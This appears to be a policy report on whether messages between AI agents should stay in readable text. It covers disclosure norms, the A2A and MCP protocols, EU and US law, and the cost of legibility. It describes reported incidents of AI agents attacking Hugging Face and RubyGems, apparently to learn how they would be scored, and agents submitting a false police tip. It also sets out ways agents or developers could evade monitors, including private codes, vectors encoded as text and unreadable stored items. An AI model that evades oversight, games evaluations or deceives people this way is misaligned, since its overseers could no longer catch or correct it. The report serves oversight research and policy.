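Publishing the figures is meant to make a decline embarrassing for the developer. OpenAI's figures on Astra drew criticism, including from a US senator, but the company already knew what they showed when it released the model. The update concedes that reputational pressure alone may not be enough.

All five indicators concern one model's reasoning, but most would also work for messages between agents. A developer could grade whether people can follow what the planner writes to the coder, or compare a monitor that sees only the agents' actions with one that also reads their messages. It could also reword the planner's messages and check whether the coder does worse. A drop in performance would be especially informative, because it might expose a private code between copies of one model.

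### A full ban or a partial one?

Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind, who both signed the 2025 position paper, have called for a stricter norm than disclosure. The DeepMind Institute, the company's outlet for essays, published their article "The case for reasoning transparency" in September 2026. According to the November update, they want developers to commit to transparent architectures, or regulators to require them. A developer that moved away from written reasoning would have to show that its model had not become harder to monitor. The Forum's brief instead puts the burden of proof on others, who have to argue that the loss is too great.

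A full ban would go further and forbid agents to pass each other anything except readable text. It would be simple to state, and most systems would already comply. But it would prohibit some fairly harmless shortcuts. If ten copies of a model need to read the same manual, the company can save time by processing it once and sharing the cache. A narrower rule could allow this if the company logged the text and could recompute the cache from it. An overseer would then know everything that had gone into the cache, but not how each copy interpreted it.

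A partial norm could let agents communicate opaquely while they draft proposals but require text once they recommend an action. In the calendar example, several planners could trade vectors while they looked for the fault. They would then have to give the coder a written plan naming the file and explaining the change, and a separate model would test the explanation. The argument for this norm is that an overseer mainly needs to know whether a plan is safe, which may not depend on how the agents arrived at it. Human engineers also use models and software to design things they could not fully put into words. Evaluators could favor proposals whose explanations are clear and survive scrutiny.

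This works best when an evaluator can check the plan on its own merits, as with a small change to a program, and much less well when the danger lies in what the plan leaves out. For example, a coder that helped draft the plan might know that "fix the time zone" meant "make the failing test pass". The agents that carry out a plan should therefore receive only the text, and preferably run on a different model from the agents that drafted it.

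It is also hard to say where drafting ends, because agents search files, run code and contact other systems while they are still working out what to do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly looking for information about how OpenAI would score them, so a rule that treated research as harmless drafting could have exempted much of what an overseer needed to see. A safer rule would require agents to produce text before using any tool that could affect something outside their sandbox, but agents can also escape from sandboxes.

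Redwood Research would instead prefer that developers avoid models with high opaque serial depth altogether. If that proves unrealistic, it wants them at least to avoid swarms of agents that communicate in opaque state. Under this fallback, a company could let a planner reason in vectors, but the planner would have to write to the coder in text. This requirement would sacrifice little accuracy in the LatentMAS experiment where agents reasoned in text, since sharing caches did not improve accuracy there. The loss could be larger if the agents already reasoned in vectors and had a lot of information to exchange.

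Redwood also describes a looser definition that would exclude very slow opaque loops, such as a memory that agents update once a day or once a week. Hidden reasoning that advances one step a day is less worrying than hidden reasoning that advances thousands of steps a minute. But a group of agents could still use such a memory to pass on a plan that nobody else could read.

Another option is to keep the text but have a separate model paraphrase every passage, which should scramble any hidden content that a person could not understand. Redwood notes that doing this throughout a model's reasoning would take a lot of compute, because the model would have to repeatedly process its own revised text. Paraphrasing messages between agents should take less, since the receiving agent has to read the text for the first time anyway. However, paraphrasing would not catch a lie in plain English, and it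 might damage file names or code that must stay exact.

### Instructions to the models themselves

A developer could also tell its models how to write to each other. Such a rule would fit naturally in Anthropic's constitution for Claude or OpenAI's Model Spec, which set out how the companies' models should behave. The rule might require an agent to write messages its user could follow, give the real reason for a request and refuse coded instructions.

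A rule like this could address shorthand and euphemisms, which none of the limits on architecture would address. Recent models might also follow it well, since Astra usually obeyed AISI's instruction about how to write its reasoning. But the same skill would help a model write a clear message that left out its real purpose, so the developer would still have to compare the agents' messages with their actions.

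The rule would have no effect on vectors, because the developer, not the model, decides whether the surrounding software sends the model's cache to another agent. A norm for models can therefore only supplement one for the developers who connect them.

| Proposal | Covers messages between agents? | Strictness | Known adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | No | Voluntary; allows opaque designs if the developer records the decision | Partial; OpenAI published Astra's decline but not a clear account of its design |
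| Frontier Model Forum | No | Voluntary; key preferences apply only "all else equal" | Hard to judge; OpenAI reportedly adopted looping |
| Redwood Research | Yes | Disclosure with outside checks; no limit on designs | A few steps, such as METR's access to raw reasoning |
| *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* | No, though most indicators could be adapted | Disclosure only | Three developers report uplift fully and the rest partially |
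| Shah and Dragan | Mainly concerns reasoning | Developer must show that monitoring has not suffered | Unclear |
| Opaque drafts, readable plans | Yes, once agents propose an action | Text required before acting | None known |
| No opaque exchange between agents | Yes | Ban | Common by default, because most agents still use text |

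## What could protocol designers and regulators require?

Protocol designers could require agents from different companies to write to each other in readable text. The two main protocols don't require this, and both can carry vectors as easily as text. Regulators can also set rules for messages within a company, where forecasters expect vectors to appear first, but existing laws mostly require reports. The EU's code of practice mentions the legibility of a single model's reasoning, but neither the code nor the main American state laws regulate the form of messages between agents.

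### What can a message contain?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, while Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent hand work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that Google published A2A in April 2025 and that more than 150 organizations now support it. In August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP, so anyone who wants a norm about messages can now propose it to one organization.

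An A2A message consists of one or more parts. In Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, each part holds text, raw bytes, a link, or any JSON value. JSON is a common format for lists, numbers and named fields. The sender can label a part with its type, such as plain text or a PNG image.

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers is a valid JSON list, so A2A allows it. The sender could also transmit it as 8,192 raw bytes, which take up about 10,900 characters in a JSON message. A key-value cache is far larger. An ordinary model with 60 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers stores two vectors per layer for every token. At two bytes per number, that comes to

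2 × 60 × 4,096 × 2 ≈ 1 million bytes per token.

At one gigabit per second, the cache for 20,000 tokens would take more than two and a half minutes to send. Many models store smaller caches, but even one an eighth of the size would take about 20 seconds. The text itself would take about a thousandth of a second. So companies that wanted to exchange vectors over the internet would probably send a few hidden states rather than whole caches.

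The other agent may not be able to use the vector. Ordinary agent software would show the coding agent 4,096 numbers written out as digits, which would probably be as useless to it as to a person. Both companies would need software that puts the vector directly into the receiving model, and a converter if their models differ. A2A gives them a way to arrange this. Each agent has a card that describes what it can do and can list extensions to the protocol. If the card marks an extension as required, other agents must understand and comply with it. A company could therefore offer an agent that accepted work only as vectors and still conformed to A2A.

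The cards could also help an overseer, because they list the types of content an agent accepts and produces. Protocol designers could define a label for vectors and require companies to use it. Anyone who read the public cards could then see which agents offered a vector channel. A cautious company could also refuse vector messages automatically, using the standard error that the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes for content an agent does not support. A dishonest company could still label its vectors as ordinary data.

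MCP is equally permissive. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July version of the specification, allows a tool to return text, images, audio, files or any JSON value. Model Context Protocol's *mcp_types* records that earlier versions required structured results to be JSON objects, which have named fields. A tool could still have returned a vector by putting it in a named field, so the July change made very little difference.

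The same specification recommends that a tool returning structured data also return it as text, so that older software can read it. For a vector, that text would be a string of 4,096 numbers, so a rule that merely required text could be satisfied by a message no person could understand. The MCP specification also recommends that a person be able to refuse any use of a tool, and that applications show users the data before sending it. Those safeguards are sensible when the agent wants to send "Delete calendar.py", but a user who saw only a vector would have no basis for deciding whether to allow it.

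A readable message can also point to something unreadable. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires each request to contain everything the server needs, or else an explicit identifier for anything the server has stored, such as bsk_a1b2c3 for a shopping basket. A planning agent could likewise tell the coder, in plain English, to use an identifier to load a stored item that consisted of vectors. An A2A link could also point to such an item. A rule about messages would therefore have to cover whatever the messages refer to.

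### What does "opaque" mean in A2A?

"Opaque execution", one of A2A's guiding principles, means that agents can work together without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tools. It has nothing to do with vectors. Ghumare explains that a company using another's agent sees the agent's card and the task's identifier and progress, but not the agent's memory, model or plan. According to O'Reilly, this protects each company's intellectual property, and an agent may still reveal some of its reasoning in a message.

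The word therefore describes the agents, not their messages. If the planner and the coder belonged to different companies, the coder's company could read "Change parser.py" but would have no right to see the reasoning behind it.

This principle gives companies a reason to avoid vectors. A cache is part of an agent's internal state and may contain information from everything the agent has read, including a customer's confidential files. A company that wanted to hide its agent's workings could control what a sentence revealed much more easily than what a cache revealed.

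But the principle also makes oversight harder when the messages are in text. METR could understand the agents' jargon in the Hugging Face incident because it had their private reasoning. If the agents had belonged to several companies, investigators would have needed every company's cooperation.

The log of messages may be incomplete as well. Under the A2A specification, the agent doing the work decides which messages to keep in the task's history, and the other side cannot count on finding a message there unless the companies have separately agreed to keep it. MCP reserves fields for standard tracing identifiers, which can show that one request led to another but not what either request meant. Requiring agents to use text would do little for investigators unless the text also had to be kept. Protocol designers could add that requirement fairly easily.

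### The case for natural language

Some engineers want agents to write to each other in ordinary language, for reasons unrelated to safety. In February 2026, *Use of Natural Language for Agent Communication* (Verma, Bertino et al., 2026) made this case to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards. It was an individual Internet-Draft with no formal standing, and it expired in August.

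Conventional software breaks easily when one side of an exchange changes its data format. In one example, an agent registers with a directory by writing "I am running on host hostname on port 1430". A language model at the directory converts the sentence into a web address, which is how the directory stores locations. If the directory later stores the host, port and protocol separately, its model can convert the same sentence into the new format, so the agents don't need the updates that a fixed format would require.

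Verma and colleagues also expect natural language to make new versions of a protocol easier to introduce. Under their proposal, the IETF would specify what information a message must contain, such as the agent's location and owner, but not how to arrange it. They compare this to an older solution for computers that stored the bytes of a number in different orders. Each machine converted numbers to a common order before sending them and back to its own order on arrival.

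The Natural Language Interaction Protocol, a standard that Ecma International published in December 2025, already works this way. Verma and colleagues report that it added little or no delay and was sometimes faster than a conventional interface, though they give no figures. They also found it convenient to have a single interface for troubleshooting, which is the closest they come to an argument about oversight. Their security section is one sentence, in which they say that the document should not affect the security of the internet.

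The argument Verma and colleagues make could even support the use of vectors. They want each message to be labeled only with its modality, such as text, images or sound, and interpreted by the receiving model. If two companies' models shared a vector format, vectors could become another modality. Verma and colleagues need a medium that still works after upgrades, and a stable vector format might do so as well as text does.

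They also recommend that the receiver send back its own understanding of a message so that the sender can check it. This would help an overseer more than the choice of language does. The coder might reply, "I will edit the date parser so that it keeps the time zone." A person reading the log would then have some evidence of how the coder understood the planner, which is what makes a message fully legible. The coder could still misreport its understanding, so the overseer would have to compare the reply with the edit.

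### Can structured messages be legible?

Vinton Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, argued in June 2026 that natural language is too ambiguous for agents. The instruction "change parser.py" is unclear if the program has two files with that name, and "move the meeting to 9" is unclear if the participants live in different time zones. People usually notice the ambiguity and ask, but agents that exchange thousands of messages an hour may guess, and a wrong guess can spread before anyone sees it.

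The planner could avoid ambiguity without vectors by filling in a form with fields for the action, the full path of the file and the reason. A person can read such a message at least as easily as a sentence, and ordinary software can check whether the file exists and whether the planner has permission to change it. Those checks don't need a language model, so they don't depend on whether the monitor understood the message.

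A form also leaves less room for a hidden code. If the planner can choose only among four actions and a thousand files, its message carries at most

log₂(4 × 1,000) ≈ 12 bits.

The note about parser.py is roughly 16 tokens long, so it could carry up to 16 × 16.6 ≈ 266 bits. It actually conveys far less, but two agents with a private code could use some of the unused capacity to pass hidden information by varying their choice of words.

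However, the form becomes less informative if designers leave out the agent's reason to save space or avoid ambiguity. Including the reason brings back free text, which may be false. Researchers met a version of this problem in the 1990s, when they designed formal languages for agents. In one of them, FIPA-ACL, the sender labels each message as an act such as informing, requesting or refusing. An agent may inform another of something only if it believes that thing is true. Critics objected that outsiders could not check what an agent believed. Outsiders have the same difficulty checking a language model's stated reasons.

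Cerf's objection therefore applies mainly to instructions, where the receiver must do exactly one thing. A protocol could use fixed fields to state what an agent should do and ordinary language to explain why. Both would be legible, and the agents would not need to exchange internal numbers.

### Where protocols stop

A protocol between companies cannot control what happens inside any one of them. Ghumare describes a planner that asks another company's agent to find a driving route. A2A covers the request and the result, but not the tools the other agent calls in its own process. If that agent were fifty copies of a model sharing a cache, the planner's company would see the same agent card and the same route.

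Protocol designers can't control how copies of one model communicate, which is where the pressure to use vectors is greatest. A developer may use MCP or A2A internally because the software is convenient, and its agents would then send text by default. But the developer could change that default without telling the Agentic AI Foundation or breaking any rule. The agents in the Hugging Face incident also coordinated without an agent protocol.

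Protocol rules are still worth having. They would keep traffic that several companies need to read in text, and they would be easy to adopt while almost everyone already complies. But only the developer or a regulator can resolve the case that worries forecasters most.

### What the European code requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to a legal rule on legibility. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models before releasing it in Europe. The report should help the Office understand whether the model changes the risks to consider for other models too. It should include any information that bears on whether safeguards still work, and the code's example is a chain of thought that people find less legible. It should also summarize any new architecture that substantially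 improves efficiency or capability.

A looped model such as Astra could fall under both headings. Constantin describes the code as turning the 2025 position paper's request for monitorability reports into a filing to the AI Office. That is broadly right, but the code sets no standard test or minimum score. A developer could comply by reporting that its model's reasoning had become harder to read and explaining how it would manage the risk.

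The code also gives examples of safeguards, including specialized communication protocols for agents and methods for making chains of thought transparent. Developers can choose other safeguards, and the code doesn't require the protocols to use text. Its example about legibility concerns reasoning inside one model, but a new way of connecting agents might count as a relevant change if it weakened a safeguard.

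Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. The Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and signatories can rely on the code to show that they have done so. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must show this another way. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A signatory that left a loss of legibility out of its report would have a weaker case that it had complied, but would not automatically be fined.

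The reporting duty has two important gaps. The report goes to the AI Office, not the public, so other companies may not learn that a competitor has adopted a more opaque design. The duty also depends on a release in Europe, so a model that a company uses only for its own research may never trigger a report, and in the AI 2027 scenario the most dangerous models are internal ones.

### What American laws require

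California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers some of developers' internal use of AI models. Since January 2026, it has required large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around oversight. They must also send the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use.

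Developers must report certain incidents within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law has no rule about chains of thought, vectors or how agents communicate.

A company has to notice deception before it can report it, and readable messages make deception easier to notice. A developer whose agents exchanged vectors might therefore have less to report than a more careful competitor, which would give companies an incentive to avoid readable messages. The requirement to publish a plan for oversight partly offsets this incentive, since the developer would have to explain how it monitored agents whose messages it couldn't read, or leave an obvious gap in the plan.

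New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's law closely but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. It doesn't require readable reasoning or messages either.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further on disclosure. It would set up a testing program at the Department of Energy and let the department demand details of a model's training and architecture. Officials who knew enough to ask could use that power to find out about loops or shared caches, but the bill wouldn't prohibit either one.

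### Why accountability may depend on legibility

Legal scholars have begun to connect opaque reasoning with responsibility for harm. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that developers must not make AI more capable in ways that make it harder for people to scrutinize. The paper opens with that year's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software service RubyGems in May, and a false tip that Anthropic's agents submitted to a real police department.

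The police tip shows what people lose if they can't read an agent's reasoning or messages. A court might want to know whether the agent believed the tip, whether it knew the police department was real, and whether anyone at the company could have noticed in time. People can't answer those questions from the tip alone, but they could answer them at least in part from readable records, as they did after the attack on Hugging Face.

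These questions would matter even more if the law imposed duties on AI agents without giving them rights, as *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and two colleagues, 2025) suggests it could. Many legal duties depend on what someone knew or intended, so courts would need some evidence of an agent's reasons. Under current law the company is responsible, not the agent, and the most useful records may be those that show what the company's staff knew, such as records of OpenAI's early sightings of the message board.

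The accountability argument has a weakness, because readable records can be used as evidence against the company that keeps them. If victims must prove what went wrong, choosing unreadable communication can protect a company from liability.

Lawmakers can reverse that incentive by making missing or unreadable evidence count against the company. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, partly does this and treats software, including AI, as a product. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. The court can also ask for the evidence in an understandable form if the cost is proportionate.

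A company that handed over thousands of caches with no explanation might find that requirement hard to satisfy. But the directive has no rule about reasoning or messages, and it mainly covers injury to people and damage to their property or personal data, so it wouldn't help a business whose purchasing agent ordered a thousand parts instead of a hundred. This approach doesn't require lawmakers to predict which technologies will make AI opaque, but it works only after someone has suffered harm and brought a case, which is too late for the worst outcomes that safety researchers worry about.

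### Disclose, pass a test or use text?

A regulator that wanted to prevent such harm could require developers to disclose how their systems reason and communicate, to show that a monitor can catch misbehavior, or to keep messages in text. These rules would catch different problems:

| What happens | Disclosure | Performance standard | Text requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of a model start sharing caches | Caught if the form asks about channels between agents | Caught if the tests cover messages and the monitor does worse | Caught if an inspector can examine the system |
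| Two agents develop a private shorthand in words | Probably missed | Caught if the shorthand appears in the tests | Missed, unless people must be able to understand the text |
| The planner gives a false reason in plain English | Missed | Sometimes caught | Missed |
| A better base model needs to write less | Caught only if the form asks for test results | Caught if the monitor does worse | Missed |

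A disclosure rule is the easiest to justify, because developers already know how they have connected their agents and wouldn't have to change anything. A developer could evade the rule by answering vaguely, such as by comparing its design with an old model's that is also secret, or by claiming that a research prototype fell outside the rule. The disclosure form should ask whether any model can read internal numbers that another model has produced, and whether any model stores such numbers for later use. These questions would cover hidden states, caches and shared memory, and probably methods that nobody has invented yet, whereas a list of today's designs would soon be outdated.

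A performance standard measures what an overseer needs. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability to cover actions, outputs and any other available evidence, not only written reasoning. Under a standard based on that definition, a developer could use vectors if it had a good enough translator or another reliable safeguard. Regulators would not have to decide in advance which designs were acceptable.

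The difficulty lies in the tests. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95 percent confident that a monitor catches at least 95 percent of a certain kind of misbehavior. If the monitor makes no mistakes, it must catch n planted cases in a row, where

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

To show with 95 percent confidence that a monitor catches at least 95 percent of misbehavior, a regulator would have to plant 59 cases and the monitor would have to catch them all. For a catch rate of 99 percent, it would take 299 cases. These numbers are manageable, but the results apply only to misbehavior that resembles the planted cases, so each kind needs its own set. The regulator would also have to limit false alarms, since a monitor that flagged everything would pass.

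Developers could choose easy tests or train a model to write frankly during them. The model might behave differently when it suspects a test. The AI Security Institute cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly. A detailed standard written into law now could be obsolete within a year.

A larger problem is that a fixed pass mark could become a limit on capability. If models keep getting harder to monitor as they become more intelligent, as OpenAI's researchers expect, every new frontier model might eventually fail a standard based on written reasoning. Some people would welcome such a limit, but lawmakers should decide openly whether to impose one, not set it indirectly through a test score. They could also let developers make up for reasoning that is harder to monitor with evidence from the model's actions and internal states, though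 these substitutes may work less well than they appear to.

A text requirement would be clearer and would directly prevent the change that forecasters expect. An inspector could check whether the software connecting two agents passes vectors, without having to judge how well anyone understands them. But a developer could evade the rule by encoding vectors as characters, or by sending a cache alongside readable text. The rule would therefore have to allow the receiving agent to get only text from the sender, and forbid the sender from using that text to encode something else.

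Lawmakers would also have to define "agent". A company that wanted to keep sharing caches could describe its planner, critic and coder as parts of a single model, and that description might be reasonable. Developers commonly have a model process a document once and then reuse the cache for several continuations, such as alternative answers. It is hard to say when those continuations become separate agents. A definition might work better if it depended on what the processes do rather than what the company calls them. For example, the rule could apply once two processes have read different material or can use tools independently, because each then has information the other lacks.

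A broad requirement that agents communicate in text would become outdated if it prohibited useful exchanges of images or the harmless reuse of a cached manual. It could also create false confidence, because two agents could comply by exchanging short English conclusions while each reasoned in vectors.

For now, disclosure looks like the best place to start, because regulators would need to know whether vector channels exist before they could enforce a text requirement or design tests for messages. But disclosure should cover internal models, because a rule that applied only after public release would miss the agents most likely to stop using text. Lawmakers could add a narrow text requirement for messages between companies, where most agents already use text and each side needs a record it can read. Inside a company, the case for requiring text depends on how much performance developers would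 lose, which is much harder for outsiders to determine.

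## How large a legibility tax would competitors tolerate?

A developer would probably keep its agents' messages readable if this added a few percent to its costs. If it added 20 percent, most developers would need another reason to do so, such as the risk of losing customers or paying a fine if they switched to vectors. These are rough estimates, because nobody has measured the legibility tax on messages between agents. The direct measurements are of a single model's reasoning or written solutions, where the effect of legibility ranges from a gain in accuracy to a loss of more than 30 percentage points.

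### Computing, performance and delay

The legibility tax can take the form of extra computing, worse performance or delay. Suppose a company's agents can repair 100 calendar bugs with $100 of computing when they exchange vectors. If the same repairs take $120 of computing when the agents exchange text, the tax is 20 percent more computing for equal performance. If the company still spends $100 and the agents repair only 95 bugs, the tax is 5 percent lower performance for equal computing. The tax can also be a delay, such as the agents taking six days instead of five or the company releasing its next model a month later.

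A small tax in one unit can be a large one in another. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 3 points to a benchmark score. To make up a loss of 1.5 points, which is LatentMAS's average advantage over text when agents work in sequence, a developer would need

2^(1.5/3) ≈ 1.41

times as much computing, a tax of 41 percent. Or suppose a company's computing power doubles every year. It would take log₂ 1.2 ≈ 0.26 years, or about three months, to grow enough to cover a 20 percent tax. Both growth rates are invented, but three months is longer than the lead of 0 to 2 months that the AI 2027 group estimated among the top American companies.

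### A smaller model that reasons for longer

The best evidence on the computing tax comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI's study of how well a monitor can infer what a model did. It has 13 evaluations of three kinds:

- **Intervention:** Researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer.
- **Process:** Researchers choose problems with few possible solutions and check whether the monitor can find one of them in the reasoning. For a question about the speed of a muon, experts listed three.
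- **Outcome:** Researchers set tasks where the result gives the behavior away. A model that passes the tests for an impossible coding task must have cheated, so the monitor should find signs of cheating.

The score is the one Xiong and colleagues used, except that interventions need an adjustment, because a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. In the paper's example, a model picks that answer 25 percent of the time without a hint and 85 percent with one. The hint must therefore account for at least

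(0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 ≈ 71 percent

of the hinted answers, and a monitor that flags at least that share gets full marks for detection.

OpenAI studied the tax by training a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100. It gave each model reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, then ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. It compared the models' monitorability at equal average scores on three benchmarks. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one at low effort, and it was easier to monitor. This is probably because a larger model does more computation for each token, so less of its thinking has to appear in the text.

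OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" for two different drawbacks of choosing a small model over a large one. The small model needs more computing to match the large model's performance at low effort. It also performs slightly worse than the large model would if the developer spent that extra computing on letting the large model reason for longer.

The computing tax depends on the cost per token and the number of tokens. To use invented figures, if the small model cost a tenth as much per token but wrote 15 times as many, it would cost 1.5 times as much to run, a tax of 50 percent. If it also generated tokens three times as fast, the job would still take five times as long. OpenAI did not include elapsed time in its comparison, although a company whose agents wait for each other might care more about time than about the computing bill.

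The researchers trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one departed noticeably from the pattern of the others. They also measured performance on tasks similar to those in training, so a small model might lose more performance on unfamiliar tasks. The tax may also rise if, as Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers expect, more intelligent models are harder to monitor. A developer that wanted to keep monitorability at today's level might then have to use a model further behind the frontier each year.

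OpenAI also tried a method that takes less compute, asking the model follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and showing the monitor its reasoning about the reply. This made models easier to monitor, especially at low reasoning effort. The replies alone helped less, so the models' reasoning revealed more than their replies did. A developer would need extra compute only for the runs it wanted to inspect. If a follow-up took a tenth as much compute as the original run, and the developer questioned one run in 20, the tax would be 0.5 percent. A company could question a planner about its messages in the same way, as long as the planner reasoned in text.

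### The price of keeping to one language

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, accepted a small performance tax in a model it released. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that an earlier version, trained only to give correct answers in the right format, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. To discourage this, DeepSeek introduced a further reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words.

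DeepSeek rewarded the model for keeping its chain of thought in one language. A chain of thought with 950 English words out of 1,000 would earn 0.95, which DeepSeek added to the model's other rewards. In a test on a model with 7 billion parameters, language mixing increased throughout training without the reward but stayed stable with it. The reward left mathematics performance comparable and made coding performance slightly worse. DeepSeek kept it because people prefer text they can read. The full-size R1 still scored 79.8 percent on the AIME mathematics competition, compared with 79.2 percent for OpenAI's o1, so the legibility tax did not stop it from competing.

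DeepSeek designed its reward to please readers, though, and it has little to do with oversight. The reward counts words without checking whether they make sense, so o3's "disclaim disclaim synergy" would earn full marks as English. It also puts training pressure directly on the chain of thought, and the Frontier Model Forum advises against training reasoning to look nice.

Other studies disagree about whether keeping to one language lowers performance. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports significantly higher accuracy on a mathematics benchmark when models could mix English and Chinese freely. But in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), restricting a model's reasoning to Latin or Chinese characters significantly improved its answers to questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, so the tax was negative. In *x1* (2026), answers whose reasoning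 became more mixed had a net benefit of 0.26 percent on one multilingual mathematics test and 0.85 percent on another, compared with 0.21 and 0.11 percent where mixing decreased. These figures slightly favor mixing, but they don't show that it caused the improvement.

### Hiring a translator

The largest performance tax comes from training a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to judge solutions to mathematics problems. They then trained a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the small model would accept and a "sneaky" prover to write wrong solutions that would fool it. People checking the helpful prover's solutions under time pressure also became more accurate. But the helpful prover solved only 60 percent of the problems, compared with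 80 percent for a model trained only to be correct, a difference Kirchner, Chen and colleagues called the "legibility tax".

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, nearly eliminated this difference by dividing the work between two models. One learned only to solve problems, and the other to make the first model's solutions easy to check without changing their answers. On 1,024 grade-school problems, the solver alone got 57.0 percent right, and the pair got 56.9 percent. A single model trained to do both jobs got 22.3 percent, though Kim and Lee think it may have done badly partly because it couldn't reason before writing its solution. They used small models and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

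Their method mostly replaces a performance tax with a computing tax, because the translator has to rewrite every solution. A company could do the same for messages by letting a planner work in whatever way was most efficient and having a translator write the plan for the coder. However, the translator only has to preserve the solver's answer, and its explanation need not show how the solver reached it. This could satisfy a norm that allows opaque drafts but requires readable plans, though the translated plan would not reveal that the planner was aiming to pass a test without fixing the calendar.

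A developer can also pay for legibility in tokens. When Anwar and colleagues retrained a model that had learned to reason briefly, it regained some of its lost monitorability but gave up some of the tokens it had saved:

| Test | Lost monitorability regained | Token savings given up | Savings given up for each point regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 56.3% | 19.8% | 0.35 points |
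| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 42.4% | 17.8% | 0.42 points |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 23.6% | 27.5% | 1.17 points |

Regaining monitorability therefore required a token increase more than three times as large in competition mathematics as in science. The model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro and AIME stayed the same or improved, so the only drawback for the developer would have been the extra tokens.

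Extra tokens don't always improve oversight. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that wordy reasoning makes weak models worse overseers, and it counts length, repetition and backtracking against legibility. OpenAI found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, but its usual monitor was GPT-5 Thinking, a strong model. A company that used a weaker monitor to save money might pay for extra tokens and get worse oversight.

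### What would readable messages cost?

None of these measurements gives the legibility tax on messages between agents, but the speed of systems that exchange vectors allows a rough estimate. If the fourfold speed-up from LatentMAS applied to messages, keeping text would make work take 60 percent longer for agents that spend half their time on messages and 8 percent longer for agents that spend a tenth. A company that halved the length of its text messages without losing accuracy would reduce these figures to 20 percent and less than 3 percent.

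Even these figures may be too high for a rule that covers only messages. LatentMAS also replaced the agents' written reasoning, which accounts for much of its speed. An agent that already reasons in text can send what it has written, and the receiving agent only has to read it, which took a few milliseconds in the Cache-to-Cache timings. In the LatentMAS experiment that changed only the messages, the team using text was also slightly more accurate, so the performance tax was negative.

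The tax could be much higher if agents already reason in vectors, or if a planner has to summarize a thousand files for a coder that could otherwise use the planner's cache. No experiment has tested these cases. For agents that spend most of their time running tests and using tools, a tax of less than 10 percent seems more likely.

### When would a developer pay?

A developer that considered only its own interests would keep text as long as

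t × C ≤ B + d × S,

where t is the tax rate and C is the spending it applies to. B is the developer's own benefit from oversight, such as faults it can find by reading the messages. If the developer switched to vectors, d is the chance that others would detect this and S is what it would then lose in customers, fines or trust.

As an invented example, suppose C is $10 billion a year, t is 20 percent, B is $0.5 billion and d is 0.5. Text would cost the developer $2 billion and bring it $0.5 billion in benefits. For the developer to keep using text, the expected loss from detection would have to be at least the remaining $1.5 billion, so S would have to be at least $3 billion. If nobody could detect a switch, the developer would tolerate a tax of only 5 percent.

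A large developer could plausibly spend $10 billion a year. In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion, according to press reports cited by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Its operating costs were therefore about $19 billion that quarter.

Fines alone are less likely to cause a loss of $3 billion. The EU's AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose AI models at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $0.8 billion for OpenAI at that rate of revenue. For Anthropic, which told investors that its annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, the cap would be about $2 billion. The Act doesn't prohibit vector messages, so a developer would risk the fine only if it broke some other duty, for example by failing to manage a serious risk. Most of S would have to come from customers, investors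 or other companies.

Competition makes the rule harder to satisfy. If a rival switches to vectors and offers cheaper or faster agents, the developer that keeps text also loses some profit, L:

t × C + L ≤ B + d × S.

With the same invented figures, a developer that lost $1 billion in profit to its rival would need S to be at least $5 billion. Every extra dollar of lost profit raises the minimum by 1/d dollars, so lost customers matter most when a switch is hard to detect:

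| Chance of detection | Minimum S if no customers leave | Minimum S if the developer loses $1 billion in profit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $15 billion | $25 billion |
| 50% | $3 billion | $5 billion |
| 90% | $1.7 billion | $2.8 billion |

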